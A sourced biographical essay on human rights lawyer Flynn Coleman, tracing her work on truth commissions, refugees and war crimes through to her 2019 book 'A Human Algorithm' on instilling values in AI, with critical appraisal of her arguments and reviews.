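# Flynn Coleman: from human rights law to writing on artificial intelligence

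## Legal training and early work on war crimes, refugees and truth commissions

Flynn Coleman is an American international human rights lawyer, teacher and speaker. Readers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly know her for *A Human Algorithm* (2019), a book for a general audience in which she argues that people must build human values into intelligent machines. She wrote it after a first career in international human rights law, the system of treaties, courts and United Nations (UN) bodies that sets out what states owe to every person. Much of her legal work concerned mass atrocities and their aftermath.

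Most of the public information about this first career comes from Coleman herself. The biography on her website has the fullest list of her degrees and employers, and universities that have hosted her publish shorter versions. Columbia University has two, *Flynn Coleman, DIA* and *Dr. Flynn Coleman*, and the University of Milan's Information Society Law Center has a third, *Flynn Coleman*. The wording of the four pages overlaps so much that they are best treated as one source, and none of them gives dates for her early jobs.

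Interviews with Coleman add stories and motives, but the interviewers were friendly and seldom asked when something happened. The most detailed interview about her early years, Bird's *Flynn Coleman*, is undated. It is probably from 2017 or soon after, because she mentions the recent opening of a centre for law and social entrepreneurship at New York University. Winter Innovation Summit's *Deborah Burand* (2018), a conference biography of the centre's co-director, dates that opening to May 2017.

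### Georgetown and Santiago

Coleman earned a bachelor's degree in foreign service at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. She told Bird that her professors there introduced her to the Rwandan genocide and the war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and that each course left her wanting to know how people and institutions rebuild after such events. She dates her interest in human rights to a summer in Italy at age 13, when she played soccer and lived with a host mother who had faced a good deal of discrimination.

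In early 2003, *GU Student Designated Luce Scholar Finalist*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, identified Coleman as a member of that year's graduating class with a major in culture and politics and a certificate in justice and peace. A second Hoya article, *Georgetown Senior Wins Luce Scholarship*, adds that her certificate focused on international human rights law.

During her degree, Coleman spent a semester in Santiago, Chile. CIEE, which ran the programme, confirms this in its alumni profile *Social Entrepreneur, International Human Rights Lawyer, Teacher, Writer*. Coleman says that in Chile she worked with a member of the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and that she wrote her thesis on truth commissions. In a 2020 podcast, Getting Smart's *Flynn Coleman on a Human Algorithm*, she described the work as "studying with" the member. She does not name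 the member or say what the work involved in either interview.

Chile's commission was over by then. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Program's *Truth Commissions* (1997) already counted it among those that had effectively finished. Coleman took no part in the inquiry. Some years after it had reported, she was learning from someone who had served on it. In Chile she also met a cooperative of women who had lost relatives under the dictatorship, and she later credited that meeting for her business selling artisans' work.

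Her website lists further study in anthropological philosophy, bioethics and biography at the University of Chile, and a course in law and culture at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, Senegal. It gives no years for either.

### What a truth commission does

A truth commission is an official body that hears victims and records past abuses, usually without power to convict anyone. Truth commissions, trials, reparations and reforms are ways a society deals with mass abuse after a war or dictatorship. Together they make up transitional justice, which Coleman also calls post-conflict justice.

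A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime. It hears victims as witnesses, and only on matters relevant to the charge. If prosecutors cannot identify a culprit, someone whose brother disappeared may never testify in court. A truth commission can still take that person's statement, compare it with hundreds of others and publish an account of what was done, to whom and by which institutions. Some governments have also asked commissions to design reparations or gather evidence for later trials.

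How truth commissions and trials fit together depends on who holds power afterwards, and this differed between Argentina and Chile. Argentina's military rulers made thousands of people disappear between 1976 and 1983, and lost control of the country after defeat in the Falklands War. The new civilian government set up a National Commission on the Disappeared in 1983. Its report, *Nunca Más* ("Never Again"), came before the 1985 trial at which prosecutors won convictions against military leaders. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Program traces the modern wave of truth commissions to this case.

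In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet had granted the military an amnesty in 1978 that covered crimes committed since the 1973 coup. Judges who had served throughout the dictatorship kept their posts, and the Supreme Court interpreted the amnesty as broadly as it could, which obstructed investigations. The government that followed Pinochet created a truth and reconciliation commission but left the amnesty in force. For years, the commission therefore largely had to serve as a substitute for a trial, unlike Argentina's commission, which had helped make one possible.

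Where soldiers kept their immunity, supporters came to defend truth commissions on moral more than legal grounds. José Zalaquett, a Chilean law professor who later sat on his country's commission, argued in 1988 that a truthful account could help repair the harm and prevent it from happening again.

Coleman defends commissions on similar grounds. She told Bird that many people "get cut out" of legal proceedings, and that those who have lost a family and a home often want to tell their story and learn what happened to the people they lost. A commission can offer both, and it leaves a record in the hope that the abuse "will never happen again". She considers tribunals essential and does not want commissions to replace them, but she says trials leave other needs unmet, including help with rebuilding a house and the painful conversations by which neighbours learn to live together again. She also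 says the people who live in a place should lead its recovery.

One worry about truth commissions is that a government may offer the truth instead of punishment. Coleman replies that a society needs both. This answer works well for Argentina in the mid-1980s but less well for Chile, where an amnesty blocked the trials that the commission was supposed to complement. The practical choice there was between a record without convictions and very little at all. Coleman also offers no evidence in these interviews that testifying makes victims feel better or that a published record deters future abuse.

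The writing page of Flynn Coleman's website lists her paper "Post-Conflict Justice: Do Truth Commissions Work? The Legacy of Argentina and Chile" without a date or publisher. Its subject matches that of her Georgetown thesis, but the list does not establish that they are the same work.

### A year with the Asian Human Rights Commission

Coleman's first job after Georgetown, the best documented of her early career, came through the Luce Scholars programme. The programme sends young Americans to work in Asia for a year and deliberately picks people who have not specialised in the region. According to The Hoya, she heard about it from a fellowship adviser three days before the deadline and submitted her application and four recommendations on time. Sixty-five colleges could each nominate two students. The Hoya first reported that 45 nominees would become finalists and 18 would go to Asia, but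 later put the number of scholars at 15.

The Henry Luce Foundation paid for living costs, travel and a language course, and the Asia Foundation, a separate organisation in San Francisco, matched each scholar to a host. The year ran from August to July.

Before she left, Coleman told The Hoya that she hoped to compare Asian values with Western ones. During the 1990s, several Asian governments had used the phrase "Asian values" to argue that the usual list of human rights reflected Western priorities and should not bind everyone equally. Coleman already disagreed with that argument. The newspaper reported that she believed all humans share certain core values, and quoted her as saying that "in human rights you have to speak for everyone".

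The Henry Luce Foundation's directory entry, *Flynn Coleman*, lists her as a Luce scholar for 2003–2004, nominated by Georgetown in the field of law and placed in Hong Kong with the Asian Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental organisation. According to a profile by the campaign group Global Citizen, she worked for the commission in both Hong Kong and Cambodia, and she said on the Getting Smart podcast that she lived in both places as a Luce scholar. The directory lists only Hong Kong, but she may well have gone to Cambodia during the placement. No source describes her duties in either place.

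### Berkeley and the London School of Economics

Coleman then trained as a lawyer. She holds a JD, the American professional law degree, from the University of California, Berkeley, and an LLM, a master's degree in law, from the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Her biography gives no year for either. A JD normally takes three years, so if she began after her time in Asia she cannot have finished before 2007, and the LSE degree came later still. (She has since added a doctorate.)

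Coleman told Bird that she had explored several paths and chose law because lawyers contribute to so many kinds of change by drafting constitutions, working on legislation and shaping policy. She did not think law was enough by itself, and she tells her students that people can do as much good through design, film or sport.

Coleman told Getting Smart that she went on to the LSE because she wanted to combine international human rights law with behavioural economics, which studies how people really make decisions, including the predictable ways they depart from careful calculation. She also mentioned the school's research on the economics of happiness. Combining law and behavioural economics is unusual for a war crimes lawyer. She told CIEE that she wanted to bring behavioural economics into the way societies provide access to justice, and her website lists a paper on improving access to justice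 in the United States through education and empowerment.

### Refugees, war crimes and casework

Coleman's account of her legal career prominently features the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Global Citizen places her at UNHCR in Geneva. She told Getting Smart that she had done some work on war crimes and genocide in the Netherlands, which is consistent with the ICTY's location in The Hague.

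The biographies state only that she "worked with" each body, which could mean a staff post, a consultancy or a student internship. They give no title, duties, length of service or year. The tribunal closed at the end of 2017, so her work there ended by then. CIEE's profile describes a past legal career focused on crimes against humanity, including genocide, and calls her business new. Global Citizen dates the founding of that business to 2015, so most of her early legal work probably falls in the decade or so after the Luce year.

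Coleman speaks of "the work I've done in Rwanda" and of the resilience of the survivors she met, and she told Bird that she had worked with survivors of genocide. The only visit to Rwanda that a source explains, in CIEE's profile, was to find artisans' cooperatives as partners for her business. She may have done legal work there too, but no source describes any.

Her asylum work is clearer. She told Bird that she had represented people who had suffered serious abuse in their home countries and helped them to stay in the United States. Her essay for Darling Magazine on what human rights lawyers do lists asylum seekers, abuse survivors and low-income tenants as people they represent for free. Much of the rest of the list matches what she told Bird about her own career: drafting judicial opinions and speeches, preparing trials and conducting investigations. The essay specifies internal anti-bribery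 investigations, which are usually done for companies and have little to do with war crimes. She also told Bird that she had developed humanitarian technologies, probably referring to a project that used satellite images to look for mass graves.

In both places, she omits the name of the court for which she drafted opinions. Her own biography, the Bird interview and two of the three university pages mention her work for the US federal government, but none gives an agency, a role or a date.

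### Equal worth and common standards

Coleman has described the foundation of her legal work in several places, in nearly the same words. She told Global Citizen that every person is equally and intrinsically valuable "just because we exist", and she told Bird that nobody has to earn this worth. She presents this as a conviction and does not argue for it. It implies that a refugee does not lose this worth at a border, and that a government cannot grant it or take it away.

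In her Darling Magazine essay, Coleman writes that her experience at UNHCR and the ICTY taught her "both the power and the fallibility" of nations agreeing on a universal standard. The power lies in having a standard at all, and she points to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the roadmap. The weakness, she explains, is sovereignty. Each country is technically subject only to its own laws and the agreements it has made, which makes human rights harder to interpret and enforce.

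She gives no example from either institution, though both faced that limit. The ICTY had no police force and relied on governments to arrest the people it indicted, and UNHCR cannot order a country to let a refugee in. Coleman responds by putting rights ahead of statutes, writing in the same essay that human rights need people who will amend laws, change them or, if necessary, break them.

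## How she came to artificial intelligence

Coleman came to AI from human rights work, and none of her degrees is in a technical subject. When Getting Smart asked her in 2020 how AI had first caught her attention, she began her answer with a project that used satellites to look for mass graves.

### The satellite project

She said that years earlier she had been on one of the first teams to try using satellite images for humanitarian purposes. The team had to get access to the satellites and negotiate with "the Russians". It then needed a clear day, because ordinary imaging satellites photograph reflected sunlight, which cloud blocks. The team also had to work out how to find evidence of crimes against humanity in the pictures. Bodies are not visible from orbit, so analysts usually look for freshly turned earth or the tracks of digging machines where an older picture shows undisturbed ground.

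Sometimes this worked and the team found graves. Coleman remembered thinking "we've succeeded, but everyone was already dead and gone". She still thought it was important to document atrocities, and said she had done a lot of that work, but she now wanted ways to protect people beforehand. That led her to read and think more about technology and human rights, and she said AI now has to be a central part of that subject.

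Coleman's recollection is the only source for the story. She gives no year, country or colleague's name, and does not explain what the Russians controlled. Russian agencies had sold detailed satellite photographs abroad since the 1990s, so they may have been the suppliers.

The organisation is also uncertain. The podcast's unedited transcript has "Genocide Prevention Center", but Coleman may have meant the Center for the Prevention of Genocide, part of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington, DC, which supported work of this kind. The museum's *Detecting Human Rights Violations with Satellites* describes a test that Andrew Marx of the US State Department carried out as a fellow there between February and May 2013. Nothing connects Coleman with that test, and 2013 is late for "one of the first teams", since Amnesty International had already published satellite pictures of destroyed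 villages in Darfur in 2007.

An earlier date would fit her description better. Calvet-Martínez describes in *The Use of Geospatial Imagery in Myanmar for Mass Atrocity Prevention* how satellite imagery spread over two decades from governments and large companies to smaller users such as human rights groups. A team that had to bargain for its images probably worked near the start of that period. Coleman was a student in Washington until 2003 and could have joined such a project then, but this is a guess.

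Her complaint about the method is fair. The museum called the usual practice in 2013 reactive and costly. After receiving a report of an attack, a human rights group ordered high-resolution commercial images of the place and employed trained analysts to interpret them. The images could confirm that soldiers had destroyed a village. Marx wanted a cheaper method that did not have to wait for a report.

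Better technology might not have saved the people in the graves, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. Coleman does not discuss this problem in the interview. She calls the satellite project only "one of the touch points" that led her to AI, and her book is mostly about the values people build into machines rather than predicting massacres.

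### The tapestries and Malena

Before the book, Coleman also spent several years in business and teaching. The business began with the women's cooperative she had come across as a student in Chile. Its members met to learn business and financial skills and to recover together from their losses. They made arpilleras, pictures sewn from cloth scraps onto burlap, which showed scenes from Pinochet's dictatorship.

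Coleman took a suitcase full of the tapestries back to college and sold them from a table on campus, with neon brochures that explained who had made them. She told Bird that she sold out in a day, and that this later became the idea for Malena, her social enterprise (a business run to serve a social purpose as well as earn money).

Coleman founded Malena in 2015. Global Citizen describes it as a fashion line that sold scarves, jewellery and other accessories by women artisans. She looked for groups that already made things and offered them customers abroad and a website where buyers could read about the makers. One partner was a shelter in Los Angeles where women leaving homelessness made soaps and candles.

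She explained to Bird that humanitarian aid saves lives in a war or a crisis, but afterwards people need structures that let them run their own lives, including an income. Fashion Hedge, which interviewed her about the company, described its aim as connecting artisans in small communities with the global market, in many cases as a way out of poverty. According to The Thirlby's *Makers Movers Malena* (2015), the company started from respect for what people in developing countries already know and the belief that outsiders should not decide what they need, a view Coleman also takes of recovery after war.

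These profiles do not report how many artisans Malena paid, what share of the price each maker received or whether anyone's income rose, so they do not show whether the company worked. Most of the coverage was friendly publicity, and Coleman sought some of it herself. The designer Justina Blakeney, who featured Malena on her blog, wrote that Coleman had contacted her. The current biography on Flynn Coleman's website does not mention the company, and no source reports whether it is still in business.

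### Teaching law students about success

Coleman began teaching in London before she founded Malena. *Defining your own Success*, a King's College London notice from the 2013–14 academic year, describes her as a lawyer and "the founding mindfulness teacher" at the university's Dickson Poon School of Law.

The notice invited students and staff to a panel on finding balance in their studies and careers, part of a series called Fit to Perform. The other speakers were the school's dean David Caron, two of its professors, and Lord Judge, who had been the most senior judge in England and Wales until 2013.

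Global Citizen calls her course "Redefining Success: Mindfulness and the Law", and on her website Coleman calls herself the school's founding teacher on redefining success in the law. Both probably describe the same teaching. Nobody has published its syllabus or length, or said whether it counted towards a degree.

Coleman told Getting Smart that she taught at King's and at The School of Life, a London organisation, while she was at the London School of Economics. That would also put her master's degree there at about 2013. She has also taught at Parsons School of Design in New York and for General Assembly, a company that trains adults in technology and business skills.

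Coleman's talks on AI covered some of the same subjects as the course at King's, although the course was not about AI. Someone who measures success by their job will have to find another measure if a machine takes it over. By 2017 she was giving a talk on how people might rethink work and purpose in an age of intelligent machines.

### The Grunin Center

In 2017 Coleman took a post that combined her legal training with her interest in business, at NYU Law's new Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship. NYU Law launched the centre on 24 May that year in partnership with Ashoka, a global network of social entrepreneurs, and with money from Jay and Linda Grunin. NYU called it the first centre of its kind at a law school.

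The centre deals with legal problems that a business like Malena can face. An ordinary company can pay profits to its investors, but its founders may struggle to protect a social mission once those investors want higher returns. A charity's mission is protected, but it cannot share profits with investors. Founders who want both a mission and outside investment need lawyers to choose a suitable legal form and write the mission into contracts. The centre planned to research these questions, help develop courses for NYU and other law schools, and bring scholars together with practitioners.

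NYU Law's *Fellows* lists Coleman as the founding Grunin Fellow, from 2017 to 2018. Her entry doesn't describe her duties or mention clinic teaching, though several later fellows also taught in the school's International Transactions Clinic. Coleman told Bird that the centre wanted to show that lawyers can do good without joining a non-governmental organisation. *selected talks by flynn*, a list on her website, includes a talk on legal education at the Grunin conference and another at NYU on international transactional law.

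According to NYU's entry, Coleman clerked for Fausto Pocar, president of the ICTY, and for Donald Pogue, chief judge of the US Court of International Trade. Clerks often draft opinions for judges, so these are probably the courts she didn't name when she spoke of drafting opinions. Pocar was president from 2005 to 2008, which suggests she worked for him in or near those years. The entry also lists work at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher in New York, Paris and Washington, where she specialised in anti-bribery law and internal investigations.

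### First talks and essays on AI

AI seems to have become part of Coleman's public work between about 2015 and 2017. When introducing her as Malena's founder, Blakeney listed her fields as economic development, international trade law, war crimes, reconciliation and access to justice. NYU's entry for her adds technology and AI. In the Bird interview, from 2017 or soon after, Coleman said she was already speaking, teaching and writing about AI and human rights, and that AI would have an "incredible impact on every aspect of our society".

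Her earliest AI talk with a firm date was in 2017, at Atlanta Symphony Hall, during Plywood Presents, an annual conference for people who start socially minded projects. She lists the talk as "Reimagining Work and Purpose in the Intelligent Machine Age". According to Outspoken Agency, which represents her as a speaker, she asked how people will interact with AI as it becomes a larger part of their lives, and whether anyone can teach it "the characteristics of social and moral good". She also asked her listeners to think about their own part in shaping the technology.

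This is close to the main idea of *A Human Algorithm*, but in the agency's summary of the Atlanta talk it is still a question, with no answer and no method for teaching a machine right from wrong. The talk also shows how far she had moved from the satellite project, in which people used a machine to see what other people had done, to asking how a machine itself might come to behave well.

Coleman also gave a talk called "Human Rights and Technology: Through the Looking Glass" at a TEDx event. Global Citizen calls it a TED talk, but local organisers run TEDx events under licence from TED. No source gives the date or place, so the talk could have come before or after the one in Atlanta, and it is hard to tell from the title what she argued. NYU's entry calls her a two-time TEDx speaker, while her own list has four TEDx entries, including one as a student speaker at the LSE and one in Napa Valley.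 She may have listed the same event twice, or given more talks after NYU wrote the entry.

Her early essays are just as hard to date. The writing page of Flynn Coleman's website lists "Beyond killer robots" and "Are we building a partner, or a Frankenstein's monster?" without a year or publisher. The page seems to run roughly from newest to oldest, since essays on the war in Ukraine are near the top and her truth commission paper is near the bottom. The two AI essays are in the middle, below a third, "We can't just regulate — we must teach AI values". They may well be older than the book, but the order is too rough to be sure. "Enlightened technology" is further down and could be her first piece on the subject.

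The titles hint at her interests. "Killer robots" is the popular name for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners have sought a ban on them since 2013, and a lawyer who had worked on war crimes might be expected to start with them. The word "beyond" suggests she wanted to discuss more than weapons. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it, and many readers blame him for what it becomes. That reading would suit someone who thinks the makers of AI are responsible for its character, but Coleman may have used the story differently.

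Flynn Coleman seems to have been hopeful about AI from early on. Her website lists an undated press item headed "The founder of Malena reveals the positives of AI technology". It probably appeared before her book, since the headline identifies her by her business.

Coleman told Getting Smart that people eventually began asking her to speak, teach and write about AI, and that these invitations drew her further into the subject until she wanted to write a book that anyone could understand. She said the book took about two years to write. It was published in 2019, so she must have started around 2017, close to the time of the Atlanta talk and her year at NYU.

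## A Human Algorithm and the talks that followed, 2019 to 2021

Counterpoint, an American publisher, released *A Human Algorithm: How Artificial Intelligence Is Redefining Who We Are* on 1 October 2019. Coleman told Getting Smart that one of the hardest things about writing the book was how quickly the technology changed, because research she had finished would be out of date a year later. She wanted the book to cover the latest work and still be worth reading years later.

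Coleman also wanted anyone to be able to follow the book. Porchlight Books' *A Human Algorithm* (2019), a long review by a bookseller, describes the book's quick history of technology, from written language to the personal computer, and its explanations of machine learning, natural language processing and quantum computing. Most of the book, though, is about what intelligence is and what it means to be human. Coleman writes that for now the algorithm of the title, which is not a computer program, "can only be described in metaphysical terms, not scientific ones".

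*The Values Algorithm* was probably a working title for *A Human Algorithm*, not a separate book. Two booksellers, Townie Books and Ebocreations, sell the book under its published title but end their biography of Coleman with "The Values Algorithm is her first book." The Next Web's *All Articles By Flynn Coleman* has nearly the same biography with the published title in that place, so the booksellers probably used an older version. They seem to have copied the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence, and neither Coleman nor Counterpoint has confirmed the earlier title.

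Coleman was already presenting the argument in May 2019, at the Katapult Future Fest in Oslo. According to a report reposted by GotchaMobi, she said people were paying more attention to building the technology and predicting its outcomes than to its values. She also warned that machines able to redesign themselves might leave people less time to adjust than the printing press or the industrial revolution had.

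### Values and rules

Coleman uses "instilling values in AI" to mean designing machines to act on ethical principles instead of only obeying fixed rules. She explained the difference in *A Human Algorithm*, an interview with the Seattle news site Seattle24x7. People can break a rule, she said, or follow it for the wrong reason. Someone who acts on values looks for what underlies the rule and follows it only if it fits those values. A program told to reduce customer complaints, for example, could obey by hiding the complaint form.

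This is a natural view for a war crimes lawyer. A soldier who shoots prisoners on command has still committed a crime. Under the statute of the Yugoslav tribunal, a superior's order was not a defence. Coleman does not use that example in the interview, but she had already put human rights ahead of a country's laws in her essay for Darling Magazine.

A machine that obeys only the rules it agrees with is only as safe as its values, however, and its makers may find those hard to inspect. Coleman's own example of trust in technology supports safeguards and rules rather than values. She told Seattle24x7 that people once refused to ride in an elevator without a human operator. Passengers came to trust elevators, which have no values, because engineers fitted safety brakes and inspectors enforced building codes. Her argument is stronger for machines that face situations their designers did not foresee,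 where no rule fits. She also does not want to abolish rules. Counterpoint Press' description of *A Human Algorithm* gives laws, policies and oversight the same importance as values.

It is also unclear whose values a machine should have. As a student, Coleman believed that all humans share certain core values. In the book she is more cautious, accepting that people hold "competing views" about morals and principles. She hopes they can agree that the conversation is worth having, and writes that this "could be as close as we get". Diplomats can sign a human rights treaty on those terms and leave the hard cases to later courts, but engineers are less able to defer them, because a machine will do something the first time privacy and safety conflict.

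Coleman's definition of superintelligence makes the problem of building machines that care about people look easier than it is. She described superintelligence to Seattle24x7 as a speculative technology that would be "empathetic and self-aware". Researchers usually define it by ability alone, and a machine could outperform people at every task without caring about them. Coleman wants designers to add empathy, so she cannot also make it part of the definition.

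### Learning from stories

Coleman thinks one way to give a machine values is to let it learn from human stories. Designers would work backwards from films, poems, myths and fables to the values in them. She credits the idea to researchers and futurists.

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried a version of it in 2016. Their system worked out the usual order of events in an everyday errand, such as collecting a prescription, from people's short accounts of it. A simulated robot then earned rewards for following that order. Stealing the medicine would have been quicker, but the people in the accounts waited in line and paid, so the robot learned to do the same. The method teaches a machine to copy people's usual behavior, which is not always right.

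Coleman hopes that fiction can teach machines empathy as well as good manners. In Literary Hub's *Can Fiction Introduce Empathy Into AI?* she cites research suggesting that people who read a Chekhov story thought about their own personalities in a new way, and Steven Pinker's description of fiction as "empathy technology". She also reports the argument that literary fiction improves theory of mind, the ability to understand what others feel, intend and think, which she says machines would need. The evidence that fiction has this effect is weaker than she suggests. A well-known 2013 experiment found that a few minutes of literary fiction made people better at reading emotions, but other teams that repeated it did not find the effect. Even if fiction did improve empathy in human readers, that would not show that a program gains empathy from the same books.

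Stories matter in her legal work. Truth commissions collect them, and an asylum lawyer has to make a judge understand what happened to one person. In *Reading with... Flynn Coleman*, a Shelf Awareness interview about her favourite books, she called storytelling "our most essential human technology". Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text, including fiction, but their makers still have to train them further to behave well.

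### Who designs the machines

Coleman's most practical proposal is to change who builds AI. She told Seattle24x7 that technology has no bias of its own and inherits it from the people who "code, program and design it". Her evidence was that 70 percent of computer science majors at Stanford were male, and that Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Microsoft, had seen "a sea of dudes" in the audience at a technology conference. She named groups trying to change this, including Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning.

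Coleman wants a balance of men and women, and on the Getting Smart podcast she also called for diversity in race, age, disability and ways of thinking. She said there that being a human rights lawyer did not give her the experience of people who face other kinds of discrimination.

Algorithmic bias, the unfair treatment of a group by an automated system, can also come from data, and a more varied team alone would not remove it. In predictive policing, one of Coleman's examples, a program trained on arrest records will send more officers to the districts where police already make the most arrests. Those officers make further arrests, which go into the records and seem to confirm the forecast. The program can do this without any information about race. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Coleman comes close to this idea when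 she objects that such systems mark people out for living in a poor neighbourhood or knowing someone with a conviction.

She is less careful when she says that police forces using predictive systems fail to identify people with black skin. That is a fault of face recognition, a different technology. A force can use either without the other, and their faults need different remedies.

### The octopus

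Coleman doubts that engineers should take the human brain as their model. Her favourite counterexample is Billye, a giant Pacific octopus at the Seattle Aquarium. Billye and the other octopuses there could open an ordinary jar of food in under a minute. Biologists then gave her a herring inside a medicine bottle with a childproof cap, which opens only when pushed down and turned at the same time. She opened it in just under 55 minutes, and with practice she could do it in about five.

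About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can work on separate tasks at the same time. Coleman told Seattle24x7 that scientists at Raytheon, an American defence company, thought this arrangement would suit robots exploring distant planets better than human-like intelligence. A robot far from Earth cannot wait for instructions about every movement, so it helps if its parts can solve some problems themselves. Coleman also thinks copying the human brain's 86 billion neurons may be impossible, which she treats in the book as an opportunity to appreciate other kinds of intelligence.

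The octopus is good evidence that intelligence can take more than one form. But if a machine's intelligence is unlike ours, people may find it harder to teach the machine human values and to tell whether it has learned them. Coleman wants machines to have both a different kind of intelligence and human values, and does not say in these interviews how the two fit together.

Her interest in other species follows from her belief in equal worth. She told Getting Smart that animals and ecosystems also deserve respect, dignity and rights. In the book she considers rights for machines too, and calls the law's treatment of companies as persons a precedent. The precedent is limited, because legal personhood lets a company own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, but isn't based on a belief that the company has feelings.

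### Treaties as models

Coleman drew most on her legal training when she discussed how to regulate AI. There were, in her words, no "AI rules and treaties" when she wrote the book. She suggested to Seattle24x7 that lawyers could learn how to write them by studying the successes and failures of climate protocols, constitutional amendments and the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons.

The treaties she chose as models have had very different results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit factories and have watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Coleman had encountered the same problem of sovereignty in human rights law.

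AI is also harder to inspect than a chemical plant, since anyone who has a program can copy it. The reviewer for Porchlight Books liked the book but doubted that China, Russia or the world's intelligence agencies would keep to a shared ethical framework. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but the treaty does not cover national defence.

### The reviews and her answer

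The reviewers liked Coleman's aims but disagreed about whether she had shown how to achieve them. In a June 2019 review of *A Human Algorithm*, the Publishers Weekly reviewer called her view of the future "relentlessly, if unconvincingly, optimistic". Coleman predicts that machines will become more intelligent than people and take many of their jobs, but she is sure that machines can be fairer and more moral than their makers. The reviewer thought the book would reassure few readers, but enjoyed its "facts and color".

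Kirkus Reviews' reviewer was kinder to *A Human Algorithm*, calling it "earnest, meaty" and saying that Coleman "necessarily operates in the realm of conjecture" because she was writing about very old questions and a future nobody could know. Library Journal, in an extract on Penguin Random House's *Praise for A Human Algorithm*, called it a "gripping, personal first book" and easy to read. A longer extract on Coleman's website adds that she looks at how people's politics, faith and biases affect technology, rather than the more usual subject of how technology affects people.

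Randall Amster made the most searching criticism of *A Human Algorithm* in his review for the New York Journal of Books. He shared Coleman's hopes and urged people to read her, but thought she had left open "exactly how to achieve the vision". She wants a wider public to help shape AI, while skilled designers are working to keep that public looking at its screens. Coleman writes that society is unready for AI and afraid of it, but Amster suggested that "we're not actually afraid enough". He also wondered what a machine would conclude about human beings if it learned from all the data devices collect on them. Counterpoint and Coleman both quote his praise at length but leave out these doubts.

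In 2020, the host of the Getting Smart podcast asked Coleman whether she was an optimist. She said it was "a rebellion to be optimistic" in such times, and that people must not give up hope. In her work on war crimes and genocide, she had seen the worst in people and also their courage. She said the best and worst outcomes were both possible, but the future "probably lies somewhere in the middle".

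That is more moderate than the book Publishers Weekly described. But Coleman gives a reason for acting hopefully, while the reviewer had asked for reasons to believe that things would go well. The book's seventh chapter partly answers Amster by proposing political and economic changes, including a basic income and less pressure on companies to report profits every quarter. In the interview, Coleman does not explain who would push these changes through against the companies that benefit from the present system. She adds that people who try to build empathy into machines become better people by trying, which could be true even if the machines never acquire any.

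### Lectures, podcasts and the pandemic

Coleman spent much of the next year and a half talking about the book. She appeared on the technology podcast *Triangulation* in December 2019, and in April 2020 she told The Social Change Career Podcast (2020) that people who work for social causes have an essential part in writing policy and law for AI. Flynn Coleman's press page also lists undated appearances on BBC World News and the BBC technology programme Digital Planet, along with local television and many more podcasts.

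Her best-documented lecture was for the Chautauqua Institution, a summer centre for lectures and the arts in New York State, on 14 August 2020. It was held online because of the pandemic and closed a week on "The Science of Us". In an interview beforehand, published in The Chautauquan Daily as *International human rights attorney Flynn Coleman to alleviate AI, technology fears*, she said that algorithms were "already racist, sexist, incredibly prejudiced and incredibly biased". She wanted the people closest to a problem to be the most involved in solving it.

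The lecture began with Billye. According to The Chautauquan Daily's *Author, international human rights attorney Flynn Coleman discusses making AI more empathetic*, Coleman then said that the pandemic had forced people to live online and shown how many had no laptop or smartphone and how little society valued its essential workers. She thought most great achievements came from people working together rather than from lone geniuses. Asked how an ordinary person could help, she talked about school boards and local government as well as programming.

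She was also asked about the link between human rights and technology, and she returned to the satellite search for mass graves. The newspaper dates that project to 2001, when she was a student at Georgetown and had not yet begun her legal career.

On 12 January 2021, Coleman spoke on "The Future of AI" in the January Series, a run of public lectures at Calvin University in Michigan. Her list of talks also includes that year's closing keynote at MTL Connect, a digital technology event in Montreal.

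Coleman spoke most about current dangers on Getting Smart, early in the pandemic. The host asked whether discrimination, autonomous weapons or surveillance worried her most, and she answered "all of them", because all three were already happening. She said little about the weapons except that they were spreading fast and that people had "major decisions" to make. A lawyer with her background could have said more, for example that a court has to decide whether the commander, the programmer or anyone at all is guilty when a machine chooses the wrong target.

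Tracking the virus was a harder case for her, because the same data could save lives and threaten rights. She said some countries were using phone data effectively, but governments could also use a frightened public's consent to seize power. She worried most about data that only a few companies or autocrats could see. She called for ethical leadership and a willingness to "hold multiple truths at the same time".

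Human rights law has a more exact test, which she did not mention. A government that restricts privacy in an emergency must have a legal basis and show that the measure is necessary and goes no further than the danger requires. Engineers could help with her worry about who holds the data. In May 2020 Apple and Google released a system that kept a record of each person's encounters on their own phone, so no government needed a central list of who had met whom.

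### The forecasts

Coleman told her Chautauqua audience that experts are often the worst forecasters, because they are shut inside their own fields and want to be right. She had relied on them herself in the Seattle24x7 interview. There she cited a survey of AI researchers by teams at Oxford and Yale, which expected machines to outdo people at translation by 2024, school essays by 2027, retail work by 2031, best-selling books by 2049 and all surgery by 2053. (The survey's published summary gives 2026 for the essays.)

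She also said that two Oxford researchers considered 45 percent of American employment at risk from computers, and that automation might affect as much as 47 percent of the activities within jobs. She seems to have swapped the numbers. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had put 47 percent of jobs at high risk in 2013, while the consultancy McKinsey had given the 45 percent estimate for work activities. Frey and Osborne counted a job as at risk if computers might become able to do it within a decade or two. Publishers Weekly restated this as a claim that AI would soon replace about 45 percent of American jobs.

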